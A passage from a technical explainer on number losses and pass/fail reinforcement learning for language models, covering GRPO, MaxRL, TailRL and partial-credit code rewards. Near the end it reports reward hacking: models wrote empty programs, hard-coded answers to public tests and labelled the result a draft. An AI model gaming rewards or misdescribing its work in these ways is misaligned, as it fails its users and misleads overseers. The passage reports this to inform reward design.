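where b(v) is −ln s(v) for the true digit and −ln(1 − s(v)) for every other digit, and s(v) is the model's score for v converted separately to a number between 0 and 1. Swapping the scores of 4 and 9 leaves the penalty unchanged, so this loss does nothing about the example of the two models. It puts extra pressure on every wrong digit, and the pressure fades as that digit's score falls.

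Digit entropy loss did better than the distance-based losses in tests by Zheng and colleagues. Across five models and seven mathematics benchmarks, it raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 3.8 points over cross-entropy, compared with 0.5 to 2.2 for NTL and 0.3 to 2.4 for the soft target. The gains were less consistent on individual benchmarks, and Mistral-7B's accuracy on SVAMP fell from 82.4% to 81.7%. When they put NTL's distances into digit entropy loss, the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from 55.1% to 54.3%. On GSM8K, both distance-based losses made that model's answers further off on average than cross-entropy did. The average error on a logarithmic scale was 0.78 with NTL, 0.77 with the soft target, 0.72 with cross-entropy and 0.63 with digit entropy loss.

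Their explanation is that digits also appear in dates, addresses and serial numbers, so a model's internal representations of them aren't arranged in numerical order. In Qwen2.5-7B, the representation of 0 is closer to that of 8 than to that of 1.

Zuo and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the MMD penalty but shuffling which value belonged to which token, so that the distances were wrong. On the clock photographs, one model scored 46.4% with cross-entropy, 68.6% with the true distances and 68.0% with the shuffled ones. Shuffling preserved nearly all of the gain over cross-entropy on this task, and about half of the gain on GSM8K.

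Chung and colleagues found the opposite for the model that grades answers. Random distances kept only 0.7 points of the ten-point gain. Extra weight on number tokens isn't enough to explain the results either. When they added a second cross-entropy term over those tokens alone, accuracy on the robot benchmark fell in five of six comparisons.

The disagreement may come from how the two tasks split numbers into tokens. In the grading task, each score from 0 to 20 is a single token, so the distance between two tokens is the distance between the scores. In the shuffling test, the model writes one digit at a time, and the distance between digits is only a rough guide to the distance between the numbers they form.

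### The place-value problem

If the target is 400, an answer of 399 is off by 1 and an answer of 499 is off by 99. Comparing digit by digit ranks 499 as closer, because it has two wrong digits and 399 has three.

| Measure | 399 | 499 |
|---|---|---|
| True distance | 1 | 99 |
| Sum of digit distances | 19 | 18 |
| Digit distances weighted 3, 2, 1 | 30 | 27 |
| Digit distances weighted 100, 10, 1 | 199 | 99 |

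No set of positive weights can make 399 score better than 499 when the target is 400. Both answers miss by 9 in the tens and 9 in the units, and 399 also misses by 1 in the hundreds, so its weighted total is always larger. Weights do help with simpler errors. For the same target, 500 and 401 each have a digit distance of 1, and a larger weight on the hundreds gives 500 the larger distance. Chung and colleagues use the 3, 2, 1 weights. Zheng and colleagues use 5, 3 and 1 for whole-number places and slightly less than 1 for decimals, which raised NTL's average in their tests from 53.8% to 54.4%.

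Chung and colleagues also add a close neighbour to the target. For 40, they might pick 39, then set the distance between the 3 and the 4 to 0 and the distance between the 9 and the 0 to 1. However, in ordinary training the model predicts each digit after the correct earlier ones. It therefore predicts the units digit after a 4, so the credit for a 9 appears to go to 49 as well as 39. Dropping the neighbour raised the average error in a small regression test from 0.092 to 0.099, a difference well within the spread between runs.

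One possible fix is to rebuild the number before measuring the error, by multiplying the model's average digits by 100, 10 and 1 and adding the results. Zausinger and colleagues suggest this as future work. Numeric token integrity loss, which Zuo and colleagues include in their comparison, penalizes the error of a rebuilt number. It nearly tripled the time per training step for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose GSM8K score rose only from 55.0% to 55.2%. *How to Leverage Digit Embeddings to Represent Numbers?* (2024) applies a similar idea to the vectors that represent digits inside the model.

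Rebuilding a number from its average predicted digits can still go wrong if training supplies the correct earlier digits. Suppose a model would write 399 half the time and 400 the other half, so its average hundreds digit is 3.5. If the correct hundreds digit is 4, the model is given that 4 before it predicts the remaining digits, so it predicts 0 for both. The rebuilt number is then 350.

Scoring complete numbers avoids the problem. One way is to multiply each number in a fixed list by the probability the model gives it and add up the results, which here gives 399.5. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, attribute this method to Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, and note that choosing the list can be difficult. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) uses reinforcement learning instead.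 Giving every integer up to 999 its own token also puts neighboring numbers such as 399 and 400 next to each other, at least when they fit in one token. But NTL lowered accuracy with these tokens, so a designer who wants them should choose a penalty that levels off.

### Regression heads and digit decoding

A regression head is a small network attached to the model that outputs one number directly and is usually trained with squared error. Because it doesn't write digits, it has no place-value problem. Zausinger and colleagues compared a regression head with NTL on the task of rating how funny jokes are. The typical error was 2.01 with cross-entropy, 1.82 with a regression head and 1.81 with NTL. NTL matched the regression head only when the model used digit tokens. With T5's original tokens, its error was 1.97.

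A regression head suits estimates better than exact answers. On the generated mathematics questions, xVal, a model with a regression head, got 10% right after rounding to two decimals, while T5 with NTL got 75%, even though both explained about 97% of the variation in the answers. Zausinger and colleagues attribute much of xVal's poor accuracy to its limited numerical range, so the comparison overstates the weakness of regression heads in general.

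Decoding-based Regression trains a small network to write a number digit by digit, using plain cross-entropy. For a number between 0 and 1, the first decimal digit picks one of ten intervals, and each later digit picks a tenth of the previous interval. The product of the digit probabilities is the probability of the final interval, so the summed cross-entropy is the log loss for that interval. Because log loss is strictly proper, the model can learn the whole distribution, including the distances between values, without a distance term in the loss.

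The price is data. For numbers written with k binary digits and N training examples, Song and Bahri show that the expected squared error of the learned distribution is roughly

c ÷ 4ᵏ + 2ᵏ ÷ N

where c depends on how steep the true distribution is. Each extra binary digit cuts the first term to a quarter and doubles the second. In their simulation with 16,384 examples, the best choice was about five binary digits. With only 1,024 examples and many digits, the network did better than the formula predicts, perhaps because it tends to learn smooth distributions.

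Digit decoding and a regression head performed about equally on artificial functions with around 100,000 training examples. Their rank correlations with the true values were 0.896 and 0.891, respectively, with five inputs, and 0.861 and 0.868 with twenty. On real datasets with up to 10,000 examples, digit decoding did better on most. Song and Bahri also compared the full distributions from digit decoding with those from a mixture of bell curves, a standard method. The mixture's log loss ranged from 0.05 to 7.49 across the datasets they highlight, while digit decoding's stayed below 0.7.

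Sampling from such a model can occasionally produce enormous errors. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) writes 72.5 as 725 × 10⁻¹, with separate tokens for the signs, the exponent and the digits. If one sample gets the exponent's sign wrong, 72.5 becomes 7,250. That can make the mean of the samples far too high but barely affects the median. Song and Bahri reduced such errors by training the network to write each number several times and taking a majority vote at each position.

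### When cross-entropy is enough

Plain cross-entropy is a sound choice when the model should learn a full distribution and has enough examples. More data can also make up for an awkward way of writing numbers. In *OmniPred* (2024), merging all of a number's leading digits into one token raised the error on one group of tasks from 0.21 to 0.73 when the model trained on a single task. When it trained on many tasks together, the error was 0.15 with or without merging.

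Chung and colleagues accept that in theory the advantage of their loss would disappear with unlimited data. In practice, an advantage can remain even with a very large dataset. NTL's eleven-point gain on the generated mathematics questions came with a training set of more than 25 million. *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of household economic behaviour, also found that adding NTL to ordinary fine-tuning improved predictions of numbers and probabilities, reducing the gap between predicted and actual distributions by 7% to 19%.

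Cross-entropy is also the right loss for numbers that serve only as names. Zuo and colleagues note that numerical distance may mean nothing for category IDs and codes. For example, a parcel sent to the neighbouring postcode still goes to the wrong place.

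## Turning a pass/fail verdict into a weight update

A penalty on digits can be differentiated because it depends directly on the model's probabilities, but a compiler's verdict on a finished program cannot. To turn that verdict into a change in billions of weights, training differentiates the probability of the output instead of its reward.

### From expected reward to an update

The expected reward, as before, is the sum of π(y) × R(y) over all possible outputs y, where π(y) is the policy's probability of producing y and R(y) is its reward. Changing the weights changes π(y) but not R(y), so the gradient of the expected reward is the sum of R(y) × ∇π(y), where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights. A language model has far too many possible outputs for anyone to compute this sum. But ∇π(y) equals π(y) × ∇log π(y), by the usual rule for differentiating a logarithm, so the gradient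 can also take the form

Σ π(y) × R(y) × ∇log π(y)

The gradient of the expected reward is an average over the policy's own outputs, so a sample of rollouts can estimate it. Training multiplies each rollout's reward by the gradient of its log probability and averages the results. This estimate is the policy gradient, and the simplest algorithm that uses it is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992.

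Next-token training raises the sum of the log probabilities of a text's tokens, which is the log probability of the whole text. With rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, REINFORCE therefore amounts to next-token training on the rollouts that passed.

In the earlier example, the model gives "42" a probability of 0.2, "41" 0.7 and "7" 0.1, so cross-entropy training on "42" changes their internal scores in proportion to +0.8, −0.7 and −0.1. Under an exact-match reward, REINFORCE makes the same change when the model samples "42" and no change otherwise. The model samples "42" a fifth of the time, so the average change is a fifth as large, at +0.16, −0.14 and −0.02. Whenever a question has one correct output, the average REINFORCE update is the cross-entropy update multiplied by the success rate, the share of rollouts that pass.

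Most algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward on that prompt. This leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π(y) is zero. Subtracting a baseline usually reduces the noise, and it lets failed answers contribute to the update. With a baseline of 0.2, a sampled "41" counts as −0.2. The update lowers the score of "41" by 0.06, and raises that of "42" by 0.04 and that of "7" by 0.02. The "fail" verdict shows that 41 is wrong but not that 42 is right, so the update also makes 7, another wrong answer, more likely.

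### Comparing rollouts on the same prompt

GRPO takes its baseline from a group of rollouts on one prompt. A rollout's advantage is

(reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

and it replaces the reward in the policy gradient. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight passes. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If four of the eight pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. A rare success therefore gets a larger push than a common one, and by the same formula a rare failure in a group with seven successes gets −2.65.

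If all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Such a group has no effect on the weights, apart from any KL penalty, but takes as much compute to generate as any other. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 has an 85% chance (0.99¹⁶) of containing no successes. At 99%, the chance that all 16 pass is the same. One common response is to discard these groups and sample others until the batch is full, which at a 1% success rate means generating nearly seven groups for each one kept. Another is to give partial credit, so that the rewards in an all-fail group can differ.

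### What each algorithm maximizes

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the quantity that training maximizes, unlike subtracting a baseline. Davis and Recht work out the difference for pass/fail rewards, where p is the success rate on one prompt. REINFORCE follows the gradient of p. GRPO with large groups follows the gradient of 2 × arcsin(√p), which is 1/√(p(1 − p)) times the gradient of p. Rejection sampling, which averages only over the successful rollouts, approximately follows the gradient of log p, which is 1/p times the gradient of p.

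All three functions rise with p, so on a single prompt they have the same best policy, one that always passes. The same is true across prompts if the model is flexible enough to reach 100% on all of them. Their best policies can differ when training has to choose between prompts. Suppose training can either raise the success rate on a hard question from 1% to 11% or raise it on an easier one from 50% to 65%. Improving the easier question adds more to the expected number of successes (0.15 against 0.10). Improving the hard one adds far more to the logarithm (2.40 against 0.26) and also adds more to GRPO's arcsine (0.48 against 0.30).

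The table shows the average push on the correct answer's internal score when a question has one correct answer. MaxRL, a newer algorithm, uses 16 rollouts per prompt here.

| Success rate | REINFORCE | GRPO, large groups | MaxRL, 16 rollouts | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
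| 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

REINFORCE and GRPO make equally large updates at a 1% pass rate and at a 99% pass rate, although a model has nearly everything left to learn in the first case and almost nothing in the second. Cross-entropy makes its largest updates where the model is most often wrong.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. They compare the choice to the one between hinge loss and logistic loss, where the better option depends on the task, so choosing a function requires experiment.

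### Giving rare successes more weight

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for log p. Its method, MaxRL, starts from the fact that cross-entropy training maximizes the log probability of the correct answer. When many outputs would pass, the natural counterpart is the log of their total probability, which is log p. This can be written as a series:

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

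Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k rollouts all fail, so each term rewards the policy for at least one success in k tries. REINFORCE follows the gradient of the first term alone, which approximates the full gradient well when p is near 1 but poorly when p is small.

MaxRL differs from REINFORCE only in dividing the summed gradients of the successful rollouts by the number of successes instead of the total number of rollouts. With N rollouts, MaxRL estimates the gradient of exactly the first N terms of the series. Its average update is the gradient of log p multiplied by the probability that the group contains at least one success. At a success rate of 1%, that probability is 15% with 16 rollouts and 72% with 128. Adding rollouts makes both methods' estimates less noisy, but in MaxRL it also brings the target closer to log p.

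Without a baseline, MaxRL's update is the rejection-sampling update that Davis and Recht analyse. Russo (2026) proves a closely related identity in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, showing that the first step of training a policy to imitate its own successes is a REINFORCE step divided by p. MaxRL also subtracts the average gradient of all the rollouts, which in practice lowers the number of terms by one. In a group of eight rollouts with one success, MaxRL's advantages are +7 for the success and −1 for each failure, compared with GRPO's +2.65 and −0.38. With seven successes, MaxRL's are +0.14 and −1, compared with GRPO's +0.38 and −2.65.

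The most direct test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Since each photograph has a correct label, a network could train on the labels with cross-entropy or on pass/fail verdicts about its own sampled guesses. REINFORCE barely improved from its low starting success rate, even with many guesses per photograph. MaxRL, trained on the same kind of verdict, closely followed cross-entropy when given enough guesses. This suggests that much of REINFORCE's difficulty with rare successes comes from how it weights them.

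In a maze task with a million different training mazes, a small model trained using MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze did better than one trained using REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) and 128 rollouts. GRPO with 128 rollouts did worse than MaxRL with 16. In another experiment, a 360-million-parameter language model trained for up to 50 passes through GSM8K, a set of school word problems. There, RLOO and GRPO improved faster at first and peaked after about 10 passes, but MaxRL overtook them after about 30 and reached a higher peak. Someone with little compute might therefore still do better with GRPO.

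The largest runs trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks, and needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same chance of at least one correct answer. This reduction requires a perfect verifier to pick out the correct sample when the model is in use. The heavy weighting could also harm training if the verifier makes mistakes. If all eight answers in a group were wrong and the verifier marked one as correct, that answer would get an advantage of +7.

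### Extending the method to graded rewards

Log p has an obvious meaning when a rollout either passes or fails, but many rewards are graded. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) turn a graded reward into many pass/fail tests, one for each threshold τ between 0 and 1. A rollout passes a test if its reward exceeds τ. The expected reward is the average probability of passing across all thresholds. Their method, TailRL, instead maximizes the average log probability of passing. If the reward can only be 0 or 1, all the tests are the same and TailRL becomes MaxRL.

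TailRL divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the rollouts that exceed it. Suppose four rollouts have rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Three of them exceed the thresholds between 0 and 0.5, so each earns 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.17. Only the best exceeds the thresholds between 0.5 and 1, so it earns another 0.5, for a total of 0.67. Subtracting the average credit of 0.25 gives advantages of −0.25, −0.08, −0.08 and +0.42. Ordinary training, which subtracts the average reward from each reward, would give −0.5, 0, 0 and +0.5. TailRL therefore discourages the two rollouts with a reward of 0.5, which ordinary training would neither encourage nor discourage.

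Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested this on programs that already work but run slowly. A model had to rewrite each one to run faster, and its reward was the speed-up, or zero if the new program gave wrong results. Copying the original guaranteed a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster and 2.1% were correct and faster. When trained with GRPO or RLOO, the model learned to copy. More than 98% of its programs were then correct, and the average reward settled just below 1. When trained with TailRL, it wrote more wrong programs, but its average reward was 2.92. With 1,024 attempts at each program, the TailRL model's best attempt was 7.7 times as fast as the original on average, while the best attempts of the other two models were no faster than the originals.

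TailRL beat RLOO here on average reward, which RLOO is designed to maximize. With RLOO, the model learned to copy before it had sampled enough fast programs to learn from them, and after that it almost never produced any, even though RLOO's target did not favour copying over faster programs. All the runs had the same training budget, and TailRL was still improving when training ended.

In mazes, too, the advantage appeared mainly when successes were rare. The reward depended on how close the path came to the exit and how short it was. Ramasubramanian and colleagues varied how often the starting model found a shortest path, from about 1% of the time down to 0.01%. At the lowest rates, only TailRL learned well. GRPO and RLOO failed to improve reliably, even though the graded reward gave them credit for getting closer to the exit. At rates closer to 1%, the methods performed similarly.

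A network that drew boxes around objects in photographs learned from the overlap between its box and the correct one. TailRL with 16 rollouts beat GRPO and RLOO with 1,024. Ramasubramanian and colleagues also computed TailRL's objective exactly, by scoring every possible box instead of sampling. This version did about as well as the best method that trained on the correct coordinates. When a model had to click on the right part of a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO had similar accuracy with one attempt, but TailRL did much better with several. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with TailRL was as likely to succeed at least once in 8 attempts as the one trained with RLOO was in 1,024.

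TailRL treats all thresholds as equally important, so the reward's scale matters. If a designer makes the gap between good and excellent outputs a larger share of the reward range, the method gives more weight to excellent outputs. Pass/fail rewards have only one gap, so the designer doesn't have to choose how to space the scale.

### Replacing a score with a coin flip

Russo describes a way to convert a graded reward to pass/fail without changing the expected reward of any output. An output with a score of 0.6 receives a reward of 1 (pass) with probability 0.6 and 0 (fail) otherwise. Its average reward is still 0.6, so the average REINFORCE update is the same as with the score itself.

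Replacing a score y with a coin flip that passes with probability y adds noise. The flip has a variance of y(1 − y), or 0.24 for a score of 0.6. Suppose one output scores 0.6 and another 0.5. The scores immediately show which is better, but with coin flips it takes about 200 per output before the expected difference of 0.1 is twice its standard error. A graded reward can therefore speed up learning even when it doesn't change what the model should learn.

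The equivalence does not hold for GRPO, because the noise also changes the standard deviation. If eight rollouts all score 0.5, their advantages are zero. If coin flips replace the scores, the group has both passes and failures 99% of the time, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these random differences into advantages of around +1 and −1. They cancel out on average but add noise to each update. MaxRL on the flips maximizes the log of the average score, which is a different objective from that of TailRL on the scores.

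Designers more often use a cutoff, counting any score above 0.8, for example, as a pass. Unlike a coin flip, a cutoff can change which output is best. Russo simulates a choice between 100 options. Ninety-nine average a reward of 0.5 but often give very high or very low ones. The other averages 0.9 and rarely gives a reward far from that. When the policy imitates its own successes, a moderately high cutoff works better than coin flips because the best option passes much more often than the others. With a very high cutoff, the erratic options pass more often than the reliable one, and training lowers the average reward.

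The coin flips do less well there because imitation improves a policy slowly when its options have similar success rates. Russo gives the example of two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A policy that starts by choosing each half the time and then imitates its successes will choose the better one 50.5% of the time. Its success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement. Russo proves that in one-step choices like this, the relative improvement in success rate equals the variance of the options' success rates divided by the square of their average.

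A learner can in principle learn from random verdicts, even when each verdict covers a long sequence of actions. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) study a learner that gets a single random pass or fail after a series of actions. The probability of a pass depends on the whole series through a logistic function. They give an algorithm whose total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes roughly halve the average shortfall. The proof assumes a finite set of situations and known features that determine the probability of a pass. A language model's designers don't have such features, so they can't use the result to calculate how many rollouts they would need.

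### How much information a verdict carries

The average information in a verdict is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is the success rate. This is at most 1 bit, at p = 0.5. At a success rate of 1%, it is 0.08 bits, because the verdict is nearly always the expected failure. Being told the right answer, when the model gave that answer a probability of 1%, carries −log₂ 0.01, or 6.6 bits.

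The gap between the information in a verdict and the information in the correct answer widens quickly as success becomes rarer. At one success in 100,000, a verdict carries about 0.0002 bits and the answer carries 16.6. If each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes a similar amount of computing power, as the usual scaling trends might suggest, a model that rises from 0.001% to 10% spends most of its training where verdicts carry almost no information. By this argument, reinforcement learning becomes practical only after other training has raised the success rate to a reasonable level.

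A verdict can't carry more information than the correct answer, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the verdict. The same formulas seem to show otherwise when the model's most likely answer has a probability above 50%, but that comparison is misleading because it uses an average for the verdict and only one case for the answer. At 90%, a verdict carries 0.47 bits on average, while learning that the most likely answer was right carries only 0.15. Learning that a different answer was right would carry at least 3.3 bits, and averaging the two cases, weighted by probability, gives at least 0.47.

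Long rollouts further reduce the information a pass/fail verdict provides per token. In next-token training, every token provides information, while a verdict arrives only after the whole rollout. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts next-token training at about 3 bits per token for most of the process. A mathematics rollout of more than 10,000 tokens yields less than 0.0001 bits per token, and a software task that takes a million tokens yields less than one millionth of a bit per token.

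The essay presents these figures as upper limits. A model may fail to absorb much of the information it receives, and some of that information, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, is worth little. A graded reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but the essay argues that a model probably couldn't use more than a few. Its untested hypothesis is that the shortage of information limits breadth, so reinforcement learning would make a model very good at the tasks it trains on, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that next-token training produced.

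However, bits per token is a poor measure of progress on a particular task, which helps explain why reinforcement learning works as well as it does. A verdict is entirely about whether a program passes its tests, while nearly all of the information in ordinary text is unrelated to that. If a model already has the necessary skills and only needs to use them more reliably, a small amount of relevant information may be enough. Each 1,000-step Qwen3 run in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* used 256 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, which gives about 4.1 million verdicts containing at most half a megabyte of information.

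This explanation is plausible but still speculative, and it has a limit. As the first argument also predicts, a small number of pass/fail verdicts won't be enough to train a model that needs to change a lot, such as one that has never seen any language.

When a model is trained to imitate its own successful rollouts, the only new information is which rollouts passed, and a policy gradient uses that too. Imitation computes a loss on every token, but the model wrote those tokens itself, so the extra losses don't make up for the shortage of information. Russo's identity shows that, on the first step, the two updates differ only in size.

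### Steering success rates towards one half

If a verdict is most informative at a success rate of 50%, designers could try to keep the model there. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, give four measures that all peak at one half:

- the information in a verdict
- the chance that a group contains both a pass and a failure
- the number of ways to pair a success with a failure
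- the average squared advantage, when the baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. If its success rate rises from one in eight to one in two, the entropy of each verdict rises from 0.54 bits to 1 bit, and the chance that the group includes both a pass and a fail rises from 66% to 99%. Going from one success to four raises the number of pairs with one passing and one failing attempt from 7 to 16. It also raises the average squared advantage from 0.14 to 0.33, where an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the other seven.

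The last measure, the average squared advantage, depends on the algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the average is 1 for any group with mixed results. Under MaxRL, it is 7 for a group with one success in eight and 1 for a group with four successes in eight. The other three measures describe the verdicts themselves, so they are the same for any algorithm. They show how much information a group provides, which is separate from how much weight a designer wants to give hard questions.

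Zhu and colleagues change the success rate by changing where rollouts start. If one or two rollouts in a group of eight pass, they have the model continue from the beginning of a successful one, which makes the task easier. If six or seven pass, they use the beginning of a failed one, which makes it harder. The update applies only to the text the model newly writes. For each of the four pass counts (one, two, six and seven), a controller lengthens or shortens the copied beginning when the running average of the new success rate drifts more than three percentage points from 50%.

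They compared this method, Prefix Sampling, with the same training recipe without it. They trained two models to fix software bugs and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, and trained two on mathematics and tested them on the 2025 AIME competition. The table shows how long each took to reach the ordinary recipe's best score or, in some cases, a score within the normal variation between evaluations of it.

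| Model and test | Steps, ordinary recipe | Steps, Prefix Sampling | Hours, ordinary recipe | Hours, Prefix Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, software | 410 | 290 | 268.0 | 172.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, software | 300 | 170 | 133.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 260 | 190 | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 230 | 140 | 49.5 | 29.5 |

Part of the saving came from wasting fewer rollouts. For the 14-billion-parameter model, about 26 of the 64 groups in each step were usable with the ordinary recipe, and about 37 were usable with Prefix Sampling. In the software tasks, replaying saved actions was also faster than having the model generate them.

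The improvement in final scores is less clear. At the step where Prefix Sampling did best, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 29.5% of the software problems, compared with 24.7% for the ordinary recipe at the same step. But the ordinary recipe later reached 27.4%, so the gap between the best scores was only 2.1 points. Each score averages eight evaluations of one trained model, so the scores don't show how much the result would vary if training were repeated.

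Zhu and colleagues also tried simpler versions of their method on the 4-billion-parameter model. The ordinary recipe took 211 steps to reach its peak training score. Always copying half of the earlier rollout cut this to 131, and the full method cut it to 110. The half-copying version produced slightly more usable groups per step than the full method (85 versus 80), so the number of usable groups can't explain the difference. But its success rates were further from the target, at 36% for the hardest tasks and 65% for the easiest. Adjusting only the hard tasks took 186 steps, so making easy tasks harder contributed a lot.

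These results support avoiding very high and very low success rates more strongly than they support targeting 50%. The comparison did not include a controller that aimed for another rate, such as 30% or 70%. The method also trains the model to finish good starts and recover from bad ones, and either could help regardless of the success rate. The controller also kept the success rate near 50% only on average. The average in each of the four cases ended up within 1.5 points of 50%, but 27% of the restarted groups were still all passes or all failures, down from 51% with the ordinary recipe.

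Prefix Sampling also needs at least one success to copy from. If all eight rollouts fail, it discards the group, just as the ordinary recipe does. Learning from those rollouts requires a reward that scores some failures higher than others.

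## Giving partial credit for code that passes some tests

Most programming problems come with many unit tests, so an incorrect program can still pass most of them. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 96 tests per problem in the CodeContests training set and 100 in LeetCodeDataset. With an all-or-nothing reward, a program that passes 99 of 100 tests gets the same reward as one that passes none.

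Partial credit can produce an update even when every program in a group fails. It is less clear whether that update helps the model write correct programs.

### Ways to score a program

The simplest check is whether a program compiles, and the strictest is whether it passes every test. Between these, designers can reward the share of tests a program passes (the test pass rate) or give harder tests more weight. They can also give some reward for each stage a program reaches, such as parsing, running and printing something.

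The table shows what five programs would earn on a problem with eight easy tests and two hard ones. The weighted column counts each hard test four times, and the ladder comes from *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026).

| Program | Compiles | All tests | Test pass rate | Weighted tests | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a syntax error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs but prints nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
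| Always prints a wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Passes the eight easy tests | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Passes all ten tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth program earns anything from 0 to 1 depending on the column, although it is equally wrong in all of them.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, traces graded penalties for failing code back at least to CodeRL, a 2022 system. The survey recommends test results as the main reward for code generation, with other signals, such as similarity to a reference program, only as a supplement.

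### The case for partial credit

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, bases the usual argument for graded rewards on experience with stalled runs. As a model trained on pass/fail verdicts improves, it starts to solve the easy problems every time but still always fails the hard ones. Only the problems it sometimes solves produce nonzero advantages, and these become fewer. The reward curve then flattens, perhaps only because the model has run out of feedback, though it looks as if the model has learned all it can. A graded reward lets the hard problems keep producing updates.

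In one run, Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics, with eight attempts per problem. Every attempt failed in about 70% of the steps, and Verma nearly cancelled the run before noticing that the model was learning steadily from the other 30%. The proportions can be similar in programming. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, all-or-nothing scoring gave every attempt in a group the same reward in 60% to 70% of groups. Under their version of partial credit, that share was below 25% for most of the run.

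Verma says a binary reward is fine if the task really is pass/fail and the model already succeeds sometimes, which describes a lot of code training. Verma also warns that a graded reward adds the risk that the model will raise its score without getting closer to a correct answer.

### Rewarding programs that only run

A reward for compiling is the easiest to earn without solving the problem, since an empty Python file is a valid program. Tiered rewards have the same weakness, because a model can earn the lower tiers without a solution.

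Sijwali and Saha designed their ladder after looking at how models failed on competition-style problems. About 60% of the failed programs printed a wrong answer and 25% printed nothing. The rest timed out, crashed or ran out of memory. A program that computes the right number but never prints it fails every test, although the fix is one line. The ladder gives this program 0.4, which rises to at least 0.6 once it prints something. But a program that prints "hello" and stops also gets 0.6. The full reward is 0.6 times the ladder score plus 0.4 times a security score. The "hello" program is harmless, so it gets the full security score and a reward of 0.76 out of 1.

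The evidence for the ladder is what Sijwali and Saha call a pilot, with 20 test problems. After imitation training, a 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote valid Python for 45% of them. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, it wrote valid Python for 60% and passed at least one test on one problem, which no other version did. Two other reinforcement-learning versions wrote valid Python for only 15% and 25% of the problems. The average rewards, 0.40 and 0.41, can't have come from the ladder, which would give an average of at least 0.45 to a model that writes valid and secure code 45% of the time. Sijwali and Saha leave the comparison with a binary reward to future work.

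Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) tried partial credit in a larger project, *Agnostics*, and dropped it. They trained models to write Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran, which have much less training data than Python. They gave partial credit to programs that ran without errors but gave wrong output, and to programs that passed only the public tests. In both cases the models tended to exploit the reward, for example by writing empty programs, or by hard-coding the answers to the public tests and describing the result as a draft.

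A model would settle on empty programs because they can earn more on average than real attempts. Suppose a program earns 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for running cleanly with the wrong output. On some problem, 5% of the model's real attempts are correct, 45% run but are wrong, and 50% crash and earn nothing. A real attempt then earns 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.14 on average, while an empty program always earns 0.2. If half of all attempts crash, real attempts earn more only when the success rate is above 12.5%. Partial credit is meant to help with problems on which success is rare, but on those problems an empty program can earn more than a real attempt.

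Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues went back to a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 for anything else. For programming languages the model could barely use, they added a few sentences of advice about the language to the prompt, which raised the success rate slightly. A starting accuracy of 0.09% was enough for learning to begin. At that rate, one pass through their 5,369 training problems, with 32 rollouts each, would produce about 155 correct programs out of 172,000. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way rivalled open models with 16 to 70 billion parameters.

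### Test pass rate against all-or-nothing

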